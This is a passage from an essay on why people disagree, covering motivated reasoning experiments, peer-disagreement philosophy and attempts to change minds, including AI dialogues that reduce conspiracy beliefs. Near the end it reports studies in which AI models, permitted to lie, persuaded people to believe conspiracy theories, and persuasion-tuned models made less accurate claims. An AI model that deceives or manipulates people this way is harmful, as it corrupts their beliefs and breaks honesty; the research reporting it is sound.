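Thaler's uninformative messages avoid this problem. His experiment had four steps:

1. A participant answers a factual question with a number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the US rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, which was 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Suppose a Republican guesses 60.
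2. A computer randomly picks one of two sources. "True News" always tells the truth, and "Fake News" always says the opposite.
3. The participant reads that the answer is greater than 60, or that it is less than 60, without learning which source sent the message.
4. She states the probability that it came from True News. The more accurate she is, the better her chance of winning a $10 bonus.

Given her guess, both sources were equally likely to send "greater than 60", so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the evidence term is zero however strongly she responds to evidence in general. Her prior trust in the source is the same whichever message arrives, so giving that prior too much weight can't make her favour one message over the other. If she trusts "greater than 60" more than she would have trusted "less than 60", only the motive term in the formula can explain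 the difference.

In a study by Thaler, about 900 Americans who preferred one party to the other answered questions on nine political topics. On average, they thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party. The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics, and it appeared again a year later with new participants. The difference was about 4 points for people who barely preferred one party and about 14 points for those with the strongest preferences. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little.

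Participants also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones. Their first guesses already tended to err in the direction they liked. The true murder rate for 2016 was 53, so the Republican who guessed 60 would receive the unwelcome message "less than 60" from True News and the welcome message "greater than 60" from Fake News.

People in such experiments might give answers that favor their side without believing them. Kahan discusses an experiment in which Khanna and Sood found that paying people for correct answers reduced political bias among numerate participants reading the gun-control table. Bullock and colleagues saw a similar effect in political quizzes, and suggested that the parties' beliefs may differ less than they appear to. Kahan replies that nobody pays voters to be accurate, so the money may give people a reason to think more carefully than they normally do.

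Thaler paid participants for accuracy and still found a partisan gap. He also let half of them revise their first guess, and they were more likely to follow a message if it suited their party. Someone who only wanted to show support for their party would already have given a partisan number and would have had no reason to move it further. Participants also tended to move away from the average guess, so their opinions moved further apart even though the messages gave them no information.

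Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that a participant might guess hastily at first, then think again when the message appears and remember more facts that favour her side. She would then be updating on evidence from her own memory. Thaler found that people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages. This suggests they didn't think harder about one kind, but it doesn't show what they were thinking about.

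The same design can test what people believe about themselves. Participants guessed how many of 100 other people they had outscored, then received a message saying the true number was higher or lower. In Thaler (2021), *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning*, men trusted the message more when it was flattering, while women trusted flattering and unflattering messages equally. On political questions, men and women were about equally biased. This gives some support to Cowen and Hanson's suspicion that people overrate their own judgement. They proposed an inborn prior as the cause, though, whereas this result suggests that some people overrate themselves because they want to think well of themselves.

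### Choosing the more welcome explanation

People's wishes can also affect which explanation they accept for the same facts. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with two carts, each holding an urn labelled X and an urn labelled Y. The urns contained purple and orange balls in different proportions. A computer picked a cart and an urn. Participants then saw the colour of one ball drawn from that urn and estimated the chance that the urn was X. A purple ball might point to X if it came from one cart and to Y if from the other, so participants had to decide how to use two competing explanations of what they saw.

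In half of the experiment, participants received the same payment whichever urn the computer had picked. In the other half, they received more if it had picked X, which gave them a reason to hope for X without telling them anything about which urn it was. Qiao created this hope without changing the evidence, so earlier political beliefs or distrust can't explain the result.

On average, the wish raised people's estimates for X by only 1.7 percentage points, but the effect varied with how they used the two explanations. More than 60% of participants weighed both, roughly as Bayes's rule requires, and the wish raised their estimates by about half a point. Around 17% relied on whichever explanation fitted the ball best, and the wish raised their estimates by 8.4 points. Qiao suggests that a small bias can make someone who relies on one explanation switch to the other, which changes their conclusion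 a great deal, whereas someone who weighs both shifts only slightly. The size of the second group is uncertain, since it rose to about a third under a different statistical method.

Political disputes also often involve competing explanations. A fall in crime after a gun ban might be due to the ban or to a better economy, and someone who settles on one explanation can be swayed more easily by what they want. But the participants had no loyalty to urn X, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a real political attachment would influence them.

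### Whether polarisation can be rational

Dorst's argument that predictable polarisation can be rational doesn't require any motive. It concerns evidence that is easier to recognise when it points one way than the other. If Ben searches a trial for flaws and finds one, he knows it is there, but if he finds none, he can't be sure how much that should reassure him, because he may have missed one.

To put numbers on this, suppose there is a 50% chance that the trial has a serious flaw, and that Ben would spot half of such flaws. A quarter of the time he finds one and becomes certain. Otherwise, the standard account requires his suspicion to fall to 1/3, and the average is still 50%:

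1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

Dorst thinks that when Ben finds nothing, he can rationally be unsure what his evidence supports, and so his suspicion may fall less far. If it falls only to 40%, his average suspicion after searching becomes 55%, so he can predict that searching will make him more suspicious of the trial. But the search also makes him more accurate, reducing his average squared error from 0.25 to 0.17, so someone who cared only about the truth would still search. If Ben keeps looking for flaws in studies that favour the programme, and Anna in studies that count against it, their views of the programme will diverge even though each search leaves them better informed about the study in question.

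If students searched harder for flaws in the study they disagreed with, this could explain much of the result of the death penalty experiment. Dorst thinks searching this way can be a sensible use of limited time, because a study with a false conclusion is more likely to contain a flaw. A defender of the standard account can say that Ben makes a mistake if he stops at 40%, and that he would discover it if he kept a record of how many flaws he misses. Ben can also foresee that his searches will push him one way, and he could correct for this by examining the studies he agrees with just as closely. If he foresees the bias and still doesn't correct for it, it is harder to believe that he cares only about the truth.

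Hutmacher and colleagues point out that experiments can't settle what counts as rational here. Some philosophers and psychologists think it is rational to be more critical of evidence that conflicts with well-founded beliefs. Others think people should judge a study's quality only by its methods, so it is a mistake to criticize methods they would have praised had the result been different. Dorst's argument explains the results of Thaler's experiment less easily, because participants had no study to check for flaws.

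### How much motive explains

We can roughly compare Thaler's effect with the disagreement between Anna and Ben. His participants put the chance that a message was true at about 62% when it was welcome and 53% when it was unwelcome, which are odds of about 1.6 and 1.1. Two people on opposite sides who read the same message would therefore end up with odds that differ by a factor of about 1.45. Anna's odds were 36 times Ben's, so it would take about ten messages to produce their disagreement if each had its full effect and none contained any information.

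Real evidence does contain information. A factor of 1.45 between the two sides means that the wish multiplies or divides a person's odds by about 1.2. Suppose Ben and a neutral observer both start at even odds and read three independent trials in favour of the programme, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The observer's odds rise to 27 to 1, or 96%. If Ben's wish divides his odds by 1.2 each time, his still rise to about 16 to 1, or 94%. But if each trial had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, the observer would become slightly more confident and Ben slightly less. A bias of this size determines what people believe only when the evidence is weak or evenly balanced. Thaler likewise expects precise information to reduce polarisation among motivated reasoners.

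This calculation may understate the effect of motive, because people can also avoid unwelcome trials altogether, and Ben may care much more about a programme he wrote than a stranger does about a party. Thaler measured how much each participant favoured welcome messages. This bias accounted for 13% of the variation in how partisan their original guesses were, whereas age, sex, race, education, income, religion and how their state had voted together accounted for 7%. The true link may be stronger, because a few messages per person give only a noisy measure of bias. But the link is only a correlation, and some of it could arise because people who hold partisan beliefs for other reasons become attached to them.

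Nearly all of these experiments tested members of the public on topics that researchers chose because the parties disagreed about them. Experts working in their own field may be less biased. Kahan describes a study in which judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public interpreted ambiguous laws, with the facts of each case altered to appeal to one political side or the other. The public and the students divided along political lines, but the judges and lawyers did not. Kahan expects expertise to be an unreliable protection against bias outside the expert's own subject. There was also only weak evidence that ideology influenced the results of the social scientists who all analysed the same data on immigration.

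Motivated reasoning has therefore explained a modest part of political disagreement among ordinary citizens, and much less of the disagreement among experts. Researchers have not measured its effect on two informed people who have talked at length and exchanged their evidence. If Ben has a stake in the old programme and dismisses a large trial of the new one, we can reasonably suspect motivated reasoning, but he might also know something about how the school ran the trial.

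## What may be concluded about a person who disagrees

Anna and Ben have heard each other's evidence, but Ben is still far less sure than Anna that the reading programme works. She usually can't tell why, because several causes can produce the same difference in confidence. Most people in her position form an opinion of the other person anyway. Experiments show fairly clearly what they conclude, and a little probability theory shows how much of it is justified.

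### What people do conclude

In the 1990s the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described naive realism, people's feeling that they see events and political issues as they really are. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain how it gives people a low opinion of their opponents. People expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them, and when somebody doesn't, they look for the reason in that person. They may conclude that he is selfish, or that self-interest, pressure from his friends or propaganda has distorted his view.

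People are much slower to suspect such distortions in themselves. Pronin and colleagues attribute this partly to people using different evidence to judge themselves and others. Anna judges whether Ben is biased by what he says and what he stands to gain, but she judges herself by searching her own mind for signs that she favours the programme because she likes its author. Biases rarely leave any trace there, so she finds only what seem to be sound reasons.

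In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2015) reviews later research on this "bias blind spot". In one set of experiments, people read or heard detailed accounts of what others had been thinking. They believed the accounts but still saw more bias in those people than in themselves. In another study, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw him as more biased by self-interest than supporters did. These findings show that people suspect bias unevenly and that disagreement is enough to prompt the suspicion, though the suspicion may still be correct.

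Most people also keep a belief when they know that much of the country rejects it. In *Mechanisms of Belief Persistence in the Face of Societal Disagreement*, Oktar and Lombrozo gave 356 American adults one controversial statement each, such as that eating meat is immoral or that there is an afterlife. On average, participants guessed that 46% of Americans shared their view. When asked whether the disagreement made them question their view, 86% gave no sign that it did.

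Among those who kept their view, 27% explained the disagreement by saying the other side had worse evidence or was worse at judging it. One wrote, "I honestly think that people believing this are unintelligent." Another 16% said everyone is entitled to an opinion, and about 8% thought the question was subjective, very difficult or impossible to answer. More than a third gave explanations too unclear to classify. Participants pointed to evidence and competence most often when the statement was about science, and were more likely to call a question subjective or unknowable when it was about religion.

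In *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy* (2025), Oktar and Lombrozo describe four "paths" to keeping a belief that many others reject:

- People may think that those who disagree are more ignorant, biased or unintelligent.
- They may think that the question is subjective or that nobody can know the answer.
- They may expect a change of mind to harm them or their relationships.
- They may not put in the mental effort to revise the belief.

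They tested this with 1,250 Americans and 96 issues in science, politics, morality and religion. Most participants kept their beliefs, even after learning that they had vastly underestimated how many people disagreed. Together the four paths predicted who would keep their beliefs, and were also related to whether people were willing to befriend someone who disagreed.

Keeping a belief in this way isn't always a mistake. One of the statements in the earlier experiments was that vaccines do not cause autism, and someone who accepts it and thinks that people who reject it have worse evidence is right about both. The participants were also thinking about millions of strangers, not about one well-informed person they had just talked to.

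### What it costs to discount another person's estimate

Asking pairs of people to estimate the same number is a better test, because researchers can check the answer. If the truth lies between two estimates, averaging them cancels some of the error. Suppose 60% of pupils will pass an exam, and Anna guesses 50% while Ben guesses 80%. They are wrong by 10 and 20 points, but their average of 65% is wrong by only 5. If they had guessed 70% and 80%, the average would be wrong by 15 points, which is no worse than choosing one of the two guesses at random.

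Liberman, Minson and colleagues reported two such experiments in *Naïve realism and capturing the "wisdom of dyads"*. In the first, 82 people estimated how others had answered ten political questions, then saw a partner's estimates and could revise their own. If they had weighted both estimates equally, they would have moved 50% of the way towards their partners, but on average they moved only 28.6%, even though they lost money for every point of error. They also rated their own estimates as more objective than their partners', and those who saw the biggest difference in objectivity gave their partners the least weight. People who had to rate both estimates for bias before revising gave their partners more weight than people who rated them afterwards.

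In the second experiment, 130 Israeli business students estimated how many of their peers shared their views on the conflict with the Palestinians. Their average error was 18.4 percentage points at first and 16.8 after they saw a partner's estimates. Averaging their own estimates with their partner's would have reduced the error to about 15.9, so they missed about a third of the improvement that averaging would have given them.

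The loss isn't always this large. In the first experiment in *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011), another 66 business students estimated figures such as an average family's monthly spending on food. They moved about 30% of the way towards their partners' estimates, yet their revised estimates were about as accurate as averaging would have made them. They had told each other how confident they were, which may have helped them choose whom to follow. But they were more likely to favour their own estimate when the two were far apart. Averaging helps most in those cases, because the truth is more likely to lie between two distant estimates than between two close ones.

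### Who is more likely to be right

When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose Anna gives the right answer to such questions with probability a and Ben with probability b, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, then:

chance that Anna is right = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The top line is the probability that she is right and he is wrong, and the bottom line is the probability that they disagree. If both are 90% reliable, then out of 100 questions they will both be right on 81, both be wrong on 1 and disagree on 18. Each will be right on nine of those 18, so a disagreement should take Anna from 90% confidence in her answer to 50%. If Ben is less reliable, she can stay more confident:

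| Anna's reliability | Ben's reliability | Chance that Anna is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 30% | 95% |

If Ben is right 70% of the time, Anna should still take his disagreement seriously, because it raises her chance of being wrong from 10% to about 21%. If he is right only half the time, she can ignore it. If he is usually wrong, it should make her more confident.

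If the two tend to make the same mistakes, as people who rely on the same evidence often do, the more reliable one has a higher chance of being right than these figures, though equally reliable people still have a 50% chance each. In the extreme case, Anna knows the answer to every question that Ben gets right and to some others too, so she is right whenever they disagree. Her chance also depends on how many people disagree with her. If two do, and all three are 90% reliable and judge independently, her chance of being right falls to 10%.

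To use the second row of the table, Anna needs some reason to think that Ben is less reliable, and their disagreement isn't one. Suppose each of them is either a strong judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a weaker one, who is right 70% of the time, and Anna considers all four combinations equally likely. They will disagree about 34% of questions if she is the strong judge and he is the weaker one, and equally often if it is the other way round. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a disagreement doesn't favour either possibility over the other.

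One disagreement does make it less likely that both are strong judges, because two strong judges would disagree only 18% of the time. For each of them, the chance of being a weaker judge rises from 50% to 59%, so Anna should think a little less of both Ben's judgment and her own. If a long record had already shown that she was a strong judge and she knew nothing about Ben, she could raise her estimate that he is weaker to 65%, but that estimate would depend on her record as well as on the disagreement.

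The philosopher Adam Elga makes a similar argument about two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and her friend about 30, and would conclude, without checking a single race, that she is much the better judge. Her friend could conclude the same about himself in the same way, and both would in effect be acting on the self-favouring priors that Cowen and Hanson suspect people have.

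### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Conciliatory views require people to move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees, while steadfast views sometimes allow them to keep their own. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen explains his position with the standard example for conciliatory views, a restaurant bill. Two friends add a 20% tip and work out their equal shares in their heads, as they have often done before. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. When they disagreed in the past, a calculator showed each to be right equally often, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Even most opponents of conciliatory views accept that the first friend should become much less confident and think $43 hardly more likely than $45.

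Christensen thinks the disagreement between conciliatory and steadfast views depends on whether one accepts a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, people deciding how much weight to give another person's belief shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind their own. The friend who got $43 can consider past records, tiredness and wine, but she can't argue that $45 must be a mistake because the answer is $43. If that argument were allowed, a beginner could use it to dismiss any number of experts.

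The principle needs careful wording because, as Brauer points out in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean either one particular piece of reasoning or a type of reasoning. If it means only the sum that the friend did at the table, she may do the sum again and count the new result in her favour, but she may not count that result if the phrase covers every calculation of that type.

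Elga's version of the conciliatory view is the equal weight view. Under this view, a person should estimate, before working on a question, their chance of being right if the other person disagrees with them. If the two then disagree, the person should be that confident in their own answer, after adjusting for whatever they have learned about the circumstances. For epistemic peers, the estimate is 50%.

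Giving a peer equal weight doesn't always mean averaging the two credences. Christensen imagines that he is 92% confident of something, after allowing for the possibility of a mistake, and then learns that a peer who considered it separately is 91% confident. His confidence should rise above 92%, because the peer has in effect checked his work and found the same answer. Averaging would lower it slightly.

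### Whether the original evidence still counts

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Thomas Kelly argued for a steadfast view, on which disagreement is not a good reason to change one's mind. On this view, someone who has assessed the evidence correctly should keep that assessment, and the person who has misjudged it should revise theirs.

Kelly (2011) takes a more moderate position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* and no longer thinks that people may ignore a peer whenever they have assessed the evidence correctly themselves. He imagines a mathematician who shows her proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each studies it independently and declares it unsound. By the end she should be less than certain of the proof, even though it is correct. If their opinions together give her a reason for doubt, the first must have given her at least a little. Kelly calls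 such opinions higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has handled the original evidence.

Kelly still rejects the equal weight view. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, and it supports a credence of 20%. One correctly arrives at 20%, and the other misjudges the evidence and arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and they would have done so whatever the evidence supported. Kelly finds it implausible that the evidence should stop mattering as soon as they compare opinions. The view would also make rational belief too easy to achieve. If the evidence supported 30% and the two had carelessly arrived at 70% and 90%, they would become reasonable just by moving to 80%.

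On Kelly's "total evidence view", people should consider both the original evidence and everyone's opinion of it. The peers who began at 20% and 80% should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%. As the number of peers grows, their opinions make up more of the total evidence and eventually outweigh the rest.

Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the right response to only one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. The peer who began at 80% had another reason to lower his confidence, because he had misread the original evidence. He is therefore still unreasonable at 50%, and the equal weight view doesn't imply otherwise.

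Christensen also thinks that the peer who began at 20% should move to 50%, while a bystander with the same evidence should stop lower. He compares this with a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing. A participant with a 50% chance of having taken the drug should be much less sure of his answer to an algebra problem, but someone else working on the same problem can ignore whether he took it. Similarly, a bystander can weigh the two peers' opinions against each other, but neither peer can use her own opinion to check her own reasoning.

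Kelly is persuasive about what someone who had assessed everything correctly would believe. His view is harder to use during an argument, because both people will think the original evidence supports their own view, and the one who is mistaken will usually feel just as sure. The equal weight view is easier to follow, but it depends on a claim that philosophers still dispute. *More hope for conciliationism* argues that it remains unsettled whether higher-order evidence should change what people believe about the original question, but that if it should, the conciliatory view probably follows.

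Philosophers who hold the conciliatory view also have to apply it to itself, since many able colleagues reject it. Christensen told 3:16 AM, a philosophy website, that this disagreement had made him significantly less confident in the view, though he suspected he was still a bit more confident than it allowed.

### When the other person's answer is absurd

The equal weight view seems to fail if a friend insists that 2 + 2 = 5. Nobody should become only 50% confident that the answer is 4, even if the friend had always seemed competent. *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (Lackey 2008) argues that the effect of a disagreement depends on how confident a person is justified in being and on what she knows about her own condition. Brössel and Eder quote Lackey's verdict that Edwin, an acquaintance who holds such an absurd belief, is no longer a peer, even if he was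 one before. This verdict seems to break the Independence principle, because the only sign that something is wrong with Edwin is his wrong answer.

Christensen defends the principle with a second restaurant example. This time, one friend has worked out the bill on paper, checked it several times with a calculator and always got $43. The other says that she has done the same and always got $45. Two people who check their work this thoroughly almost never disagree, so one of them is probably joking, drunk or not really paying attention. The first friend can mostly rule this out for herself, but not for the other. She can therefore reasonably stay confident, and her reason for doing so doesn't depend on assuming that the answer is $43.

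Some illustrative numbers show why this matters in one restaurant and not in the other. Suppose each friend makes an ordinary slip in 5% of mental calculations, and the first friend puts the chance of a joke, drunkenness or inattention at 0.5% for the other friend and 0.05% for herself. The other friend is then only 1.09 times as likely as she is to be wrong (5.5 divided by 5.05), so she should be about 52% confident that she is right. Careful checking removes almost all ordinary slips, so the ratio rises to 10 (0.5 divided by 0.05) and she can be 91% confident.

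She could have worked all this out before seeing the bill, so it doesn't rely on the disputed calculation. The two friends differ in their evidence, because each knows more about her own state than about the other's. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, supports the equal weight view but is not satisfied with this defence, because he thinks Christensen and Elga have not explained the absurd cases properly.

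People who argue about politics or reading programmes can take little reassurance from cases where the other person's answer is absurd. Christensen notes that people almost never really dispute beliefs as secure as 2 + 2 = 4. If many well-informed people reject a claim, careful checking probably doesn't put it beyond doubt.

### Why the cause of the disagreement matters

Brössel and Eder observe that conciliatory views usually ignore where a disagreement comes from. Splitting the difference works in the first restaurant case, where one of two equally good judges has probably made a mistake, but it can give the wrong answer when people have different evidence. If Anna and Ben both start at even odds, and each has independent evidence that takes them to odds of 4:1, or 80%, their combined odds are 16:1, or 94%. Averaging would leave them at 80%. The 69% they reached by pooling opposing evidence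 wasn't the midpoint either. Anna has no reason in either case to think less of Ben's judgement.

If two people have the same evidence but different priors, the right response depends partly on whether permissivism is true, that is, whether the same evidence can make more than one level of confidence reasonable. Kelly imagines two people, one 70% confident and the other slightly less, who both accept that either figure is reasonable. He doesn't see why either should change his or her confidence. It is harder to believe that 90% and 20% are both reasonable. But even if one of them is not, the mistake may be in a starting assumption, and the disagreement doesn't show who made it.

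In a purely verbal dispute, neither person needs to change any belief about the programme. If Ben disagrees because of motivated reasoning, Anna should discount his opinion. If he would have said 20% however good the programme was, his estimate has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she can ignore it. But she should not discount the evidence he cites, because a trial may be sound whatever he hopes it shows.

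Anna often won't know why Ben disagrees, and then she has to allow for several causes. Suppose that after hearing him out, she thinks his 20% is equally likely to reflect what he saw in the classroom or only his loyalty to the old programme. She should be at 69% in the first case and stay at 90% in the second, so she should settle at about 80%.

### Opponents who disagree about everything

Elga doesn't think the equal weight view requires people to give up nearly all their political and philosophical convictions, even though intelligent and well-informed people reject most of them. He compares a dispute over 5,243,324 × 922 with a dispute over abortion. In the multiplication dispute, someone can judge a friend's skill from her training and past results without knowing the answer.

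With abortion, it is much harder to assess the other person without relying on the matter in dispute. Two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum will probably disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions. So even if they set aside their reasoning about abortion itself, neither expects the other to be right about it, and neither regards the other as a peer. People are rarely peers in the strict sense, but these two may have this reason to deny that they are peers even if they are equally clever and well informed.

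One objection is that the related questions are just as controversial, so each friend should treat the whole cluster as a single dispute and set aside her views on all of it. Elga replies that once someone has set aside so much, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks her friend is. She therefore has no reason to count the friend as a peer, and the equal weight view doesn't tell her to suspend judgement.

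This reply shows that the equal weight view doesn't force people to abandon their convictions, but it gives them little reason to feel secure in them. Somebody who can't independently assess her friend's reliability can't independently assess her own either. Both friends can use the argument equally well, and Elga accepts that in practice his view has people defer most to those who already agree with them. The reply also applies best to questions tied to a person's whole outlook. It applies less well to Anna and Ben, who may vote for different parties but can look up how often each has been right about earlier reading programmes.

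### Calling the other person biased

Philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that people may give less weight to a biased opponent's view. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick often discussed politics patiently and with open minds, but never settled their differences. Putnam concluded that a "complex of emotions and judgments" kept Nozick from seeing what Putnam saw. Ballantyne asks what entitles anyone to such a conclusion and examines four ways of reaching it.

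The worst argument about a person who disagrees is that they must be biased, since one's own view is correct and they are neither ignorant nor stupid. This argument could be used against any opponent, however expert, so nobody who relied on it would ever have to change their mind.

A second argument is that the evidence is so strong that only bias could explain why someone resists it. This may be true of members of the Flat Earth Society who know about the photographs from space. But few lasting disputes between informed people involve evidence this strong, and the experiment with the two school articles showed that people are poor judges of whether they have heard enough evidence.

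It is often more reasonable to point to something known to distort people's judgement. Ballantyne takes an example from Christensen, in which you are at a music competition and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and he turns out to be Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances. But you also need to consider what might counteract the bias. If the father is a professional judge who has trained himself not to favour his own students, you have less reason to discount his opinion.

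The last argument comes from the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who has written that he thinks he knows himself better than many other academics know themselves, and that this gives him a more neutral view of philosophy and politics. On this argument, if one side must be biased and he is not, the other side must be. Ballantyne admires his honesty, but points out that people with a bias blind spot would find the argument convincing whether or not it was true of them. He compares them to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's reasoning while leaving it feeling clear, so a pilot who knows this needs an oxygen detector and shouldn't trust her fuel calculations merely because they seem right. People who want to show that they are the unbiased side likewise need a way to check that doesn't depend on how their reasoning feels.

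Hanson proposes a strict rule in the blog post *On Disagreement, Again*. People who are about as expert as everyone else may reject an apparent consensus only if they can identify a particularly strong way in which the topic disrupts most people's thinking. A few weak clues are not enough, nor is assuming that the others are irrational in some undiscovered way.

His clearest example is his own snoring. When his wife wakes him to say he is snoring, he denies it because he doesn't remember hearing anything. She can safely disagree with him, because she heard the noise and knows that people who are half asleep are bad at judging such things. He also mentions a rock painted with words claiming that it is listening carefully. Nobody needs to give the rock's opinion any weight, because nothing suggests that it has listened.

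Hanson's third example is more controversial. He thinks he can reject many people's personal evidence that God intervenes in their lives, because their communities reward them for believing it and make them unwilling to examine the evidence. Believers could reply that some intellectuals gain status by being atheists. Hanson also warns that some people are too fond of unpopular ideas because they like to see themselves as courageous freethinkers. Social rewards can distort belief on either side, so one needs to show how strongly a reward affects belief, not just that the reward exists.

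He also suggests a test for people who think they are less biased or more intelligent than their opponents. They should ask whether they usually defer to those who do better on the same measures. If not, they are probably too stubborn, however well they do on those measures. His rule is a little more lenient towards specialists who know a subject nearly as well as anyone but have no credentials to prove it, since other people may not have listened to them yet.

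Ben wrote the old reading programme, which is specific evidence that his judgement of the new one may be biased. The evidence isn't very strong, since political wishes shifted people's judgements only slightly in Thaler's experiment. Ben may care more about his programme than those people cared about politics, but Anna would have a much better reason to discount his opinion if she found that he had praised a trial with the same design when it favoured his programme.

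## Methods of resolving disagreement and what their results show about its causes

Anna could also learn why Ben disagrees by trying to end the disagreement. If she gives him the report of the trial and he changes his mind, he probably lacked evidence. Researchers have tried this and other methods on thousands of people, and the results suggest why those people had disagreed.

When a method resolves a disagreement, how strongly this points to a particular cause depends on how often the method would have worked if the cause were different. Suppose Anna plans to show Ben a report, and thinks it equally likely that he lacks evidence and that he has some other reason to disagree. She expects him to agree with her after reading it 80% of the time if he lacks evidence. If he doesn't lack evidence, she expects him to agree 30% of the time, perhaps because he is tired of arguing. If he agrees, the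 likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and she should be 73% sure that he lacked evidence. If he still disagrees, there is a 22% chance that he lacked it, since he may not have trusted the report.

A remedy can also succeed without addressing the original cause of a disagreement. Ben may have avoided reading about the trial because he wrote the old programme. If the report changes his mind, he was at 20% because he lacked evidence, but he lacked it because of what he wanted.

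### Giving people the evidence they lack

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for this remedy, because many psychologists thought that people held these beliefs to satisfy psychological needs and would ignore evidence against them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that nobody had offered believers good enough evidence. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against the theory in a short conversation that addressed those reasons. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

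The conversations with AI chatbots reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. *Science*, which published the paper, later warned readers about errors in it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* reports that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers, and the main results hardly changed. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the main results in two independent experiments.

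A conversation with an AI supplies more than facts. The AI is patient and polite, seems neutral, and answers at length. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, therefore changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (on a scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
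| Told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Told participants to expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the original. The experiment could easily have missed smaller differences, because it could reliably detect only changes that removed more than half of the effect. The AI also told many more stories when it couldn't use facts, so this version differed in more than its lack of evidence, but the stories evidently didn't make up for the missing facts.

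In a second experiment, with 903 people, some participants received a single message answering their reasons instead of having a conversation. This kept about 79% of the effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with little trust still moved by about 11 points. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human.

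So these people did lack evidence, or at least evidence that addressed their own reasons. Those who had often heard arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as those who hadn't, but people who remembered those arguments as weak changed theirs less. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people gave up false beliefs without getting lastingly better at spotting falsehoods on their own, so a person can apparently change their mind without becoming a better reasoner.

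The results count against the idea that motive alone sustains conspiracy beliefs. Even among people who said their friends and family agreed with them most, the conversations reduced belief by about 7 points more than a chat about something else. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed such theories, factual corrections also reduced beliefs tied to prejudice. But motive may have first drawn people to these theories, or kept them from looking up the evidence.

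Most participants also remained believers. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, the full conversation reduced average belief from 80.5 to 65.9, and only 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it. The available evidence also mostly contradicts these beliefs, and the people who held them often hadn't seen it, whereas two economists who have read the same papers have much less new evidence to offer each other.

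### When the evidence is false

If facts can persuade people, invented facts may too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people found it more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory.

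The truth did have some advantages, since arguments against conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for them, and a later correction could undo the harm. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 AI models were with nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Models were more persuasive when their answers contained more factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them most persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

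These experiments give us less reason to infer the cause of a disagreement from the method that resolved it. If Ben changes his mind after Anna gives him forty claims about the programme, he may have lacked real evidence that she supplied, or he may have accepted the claims because they looked like evidence and he couldn't check them all in one evening.

### Telling personal stories

People can share only part of their experience by describing it. Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021), in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, found that describing personal experiences, especially of harm, earned people more respect from political opponents than presenting facts did, because it made them seem more rational. People expect facts to earn them that respect, though.

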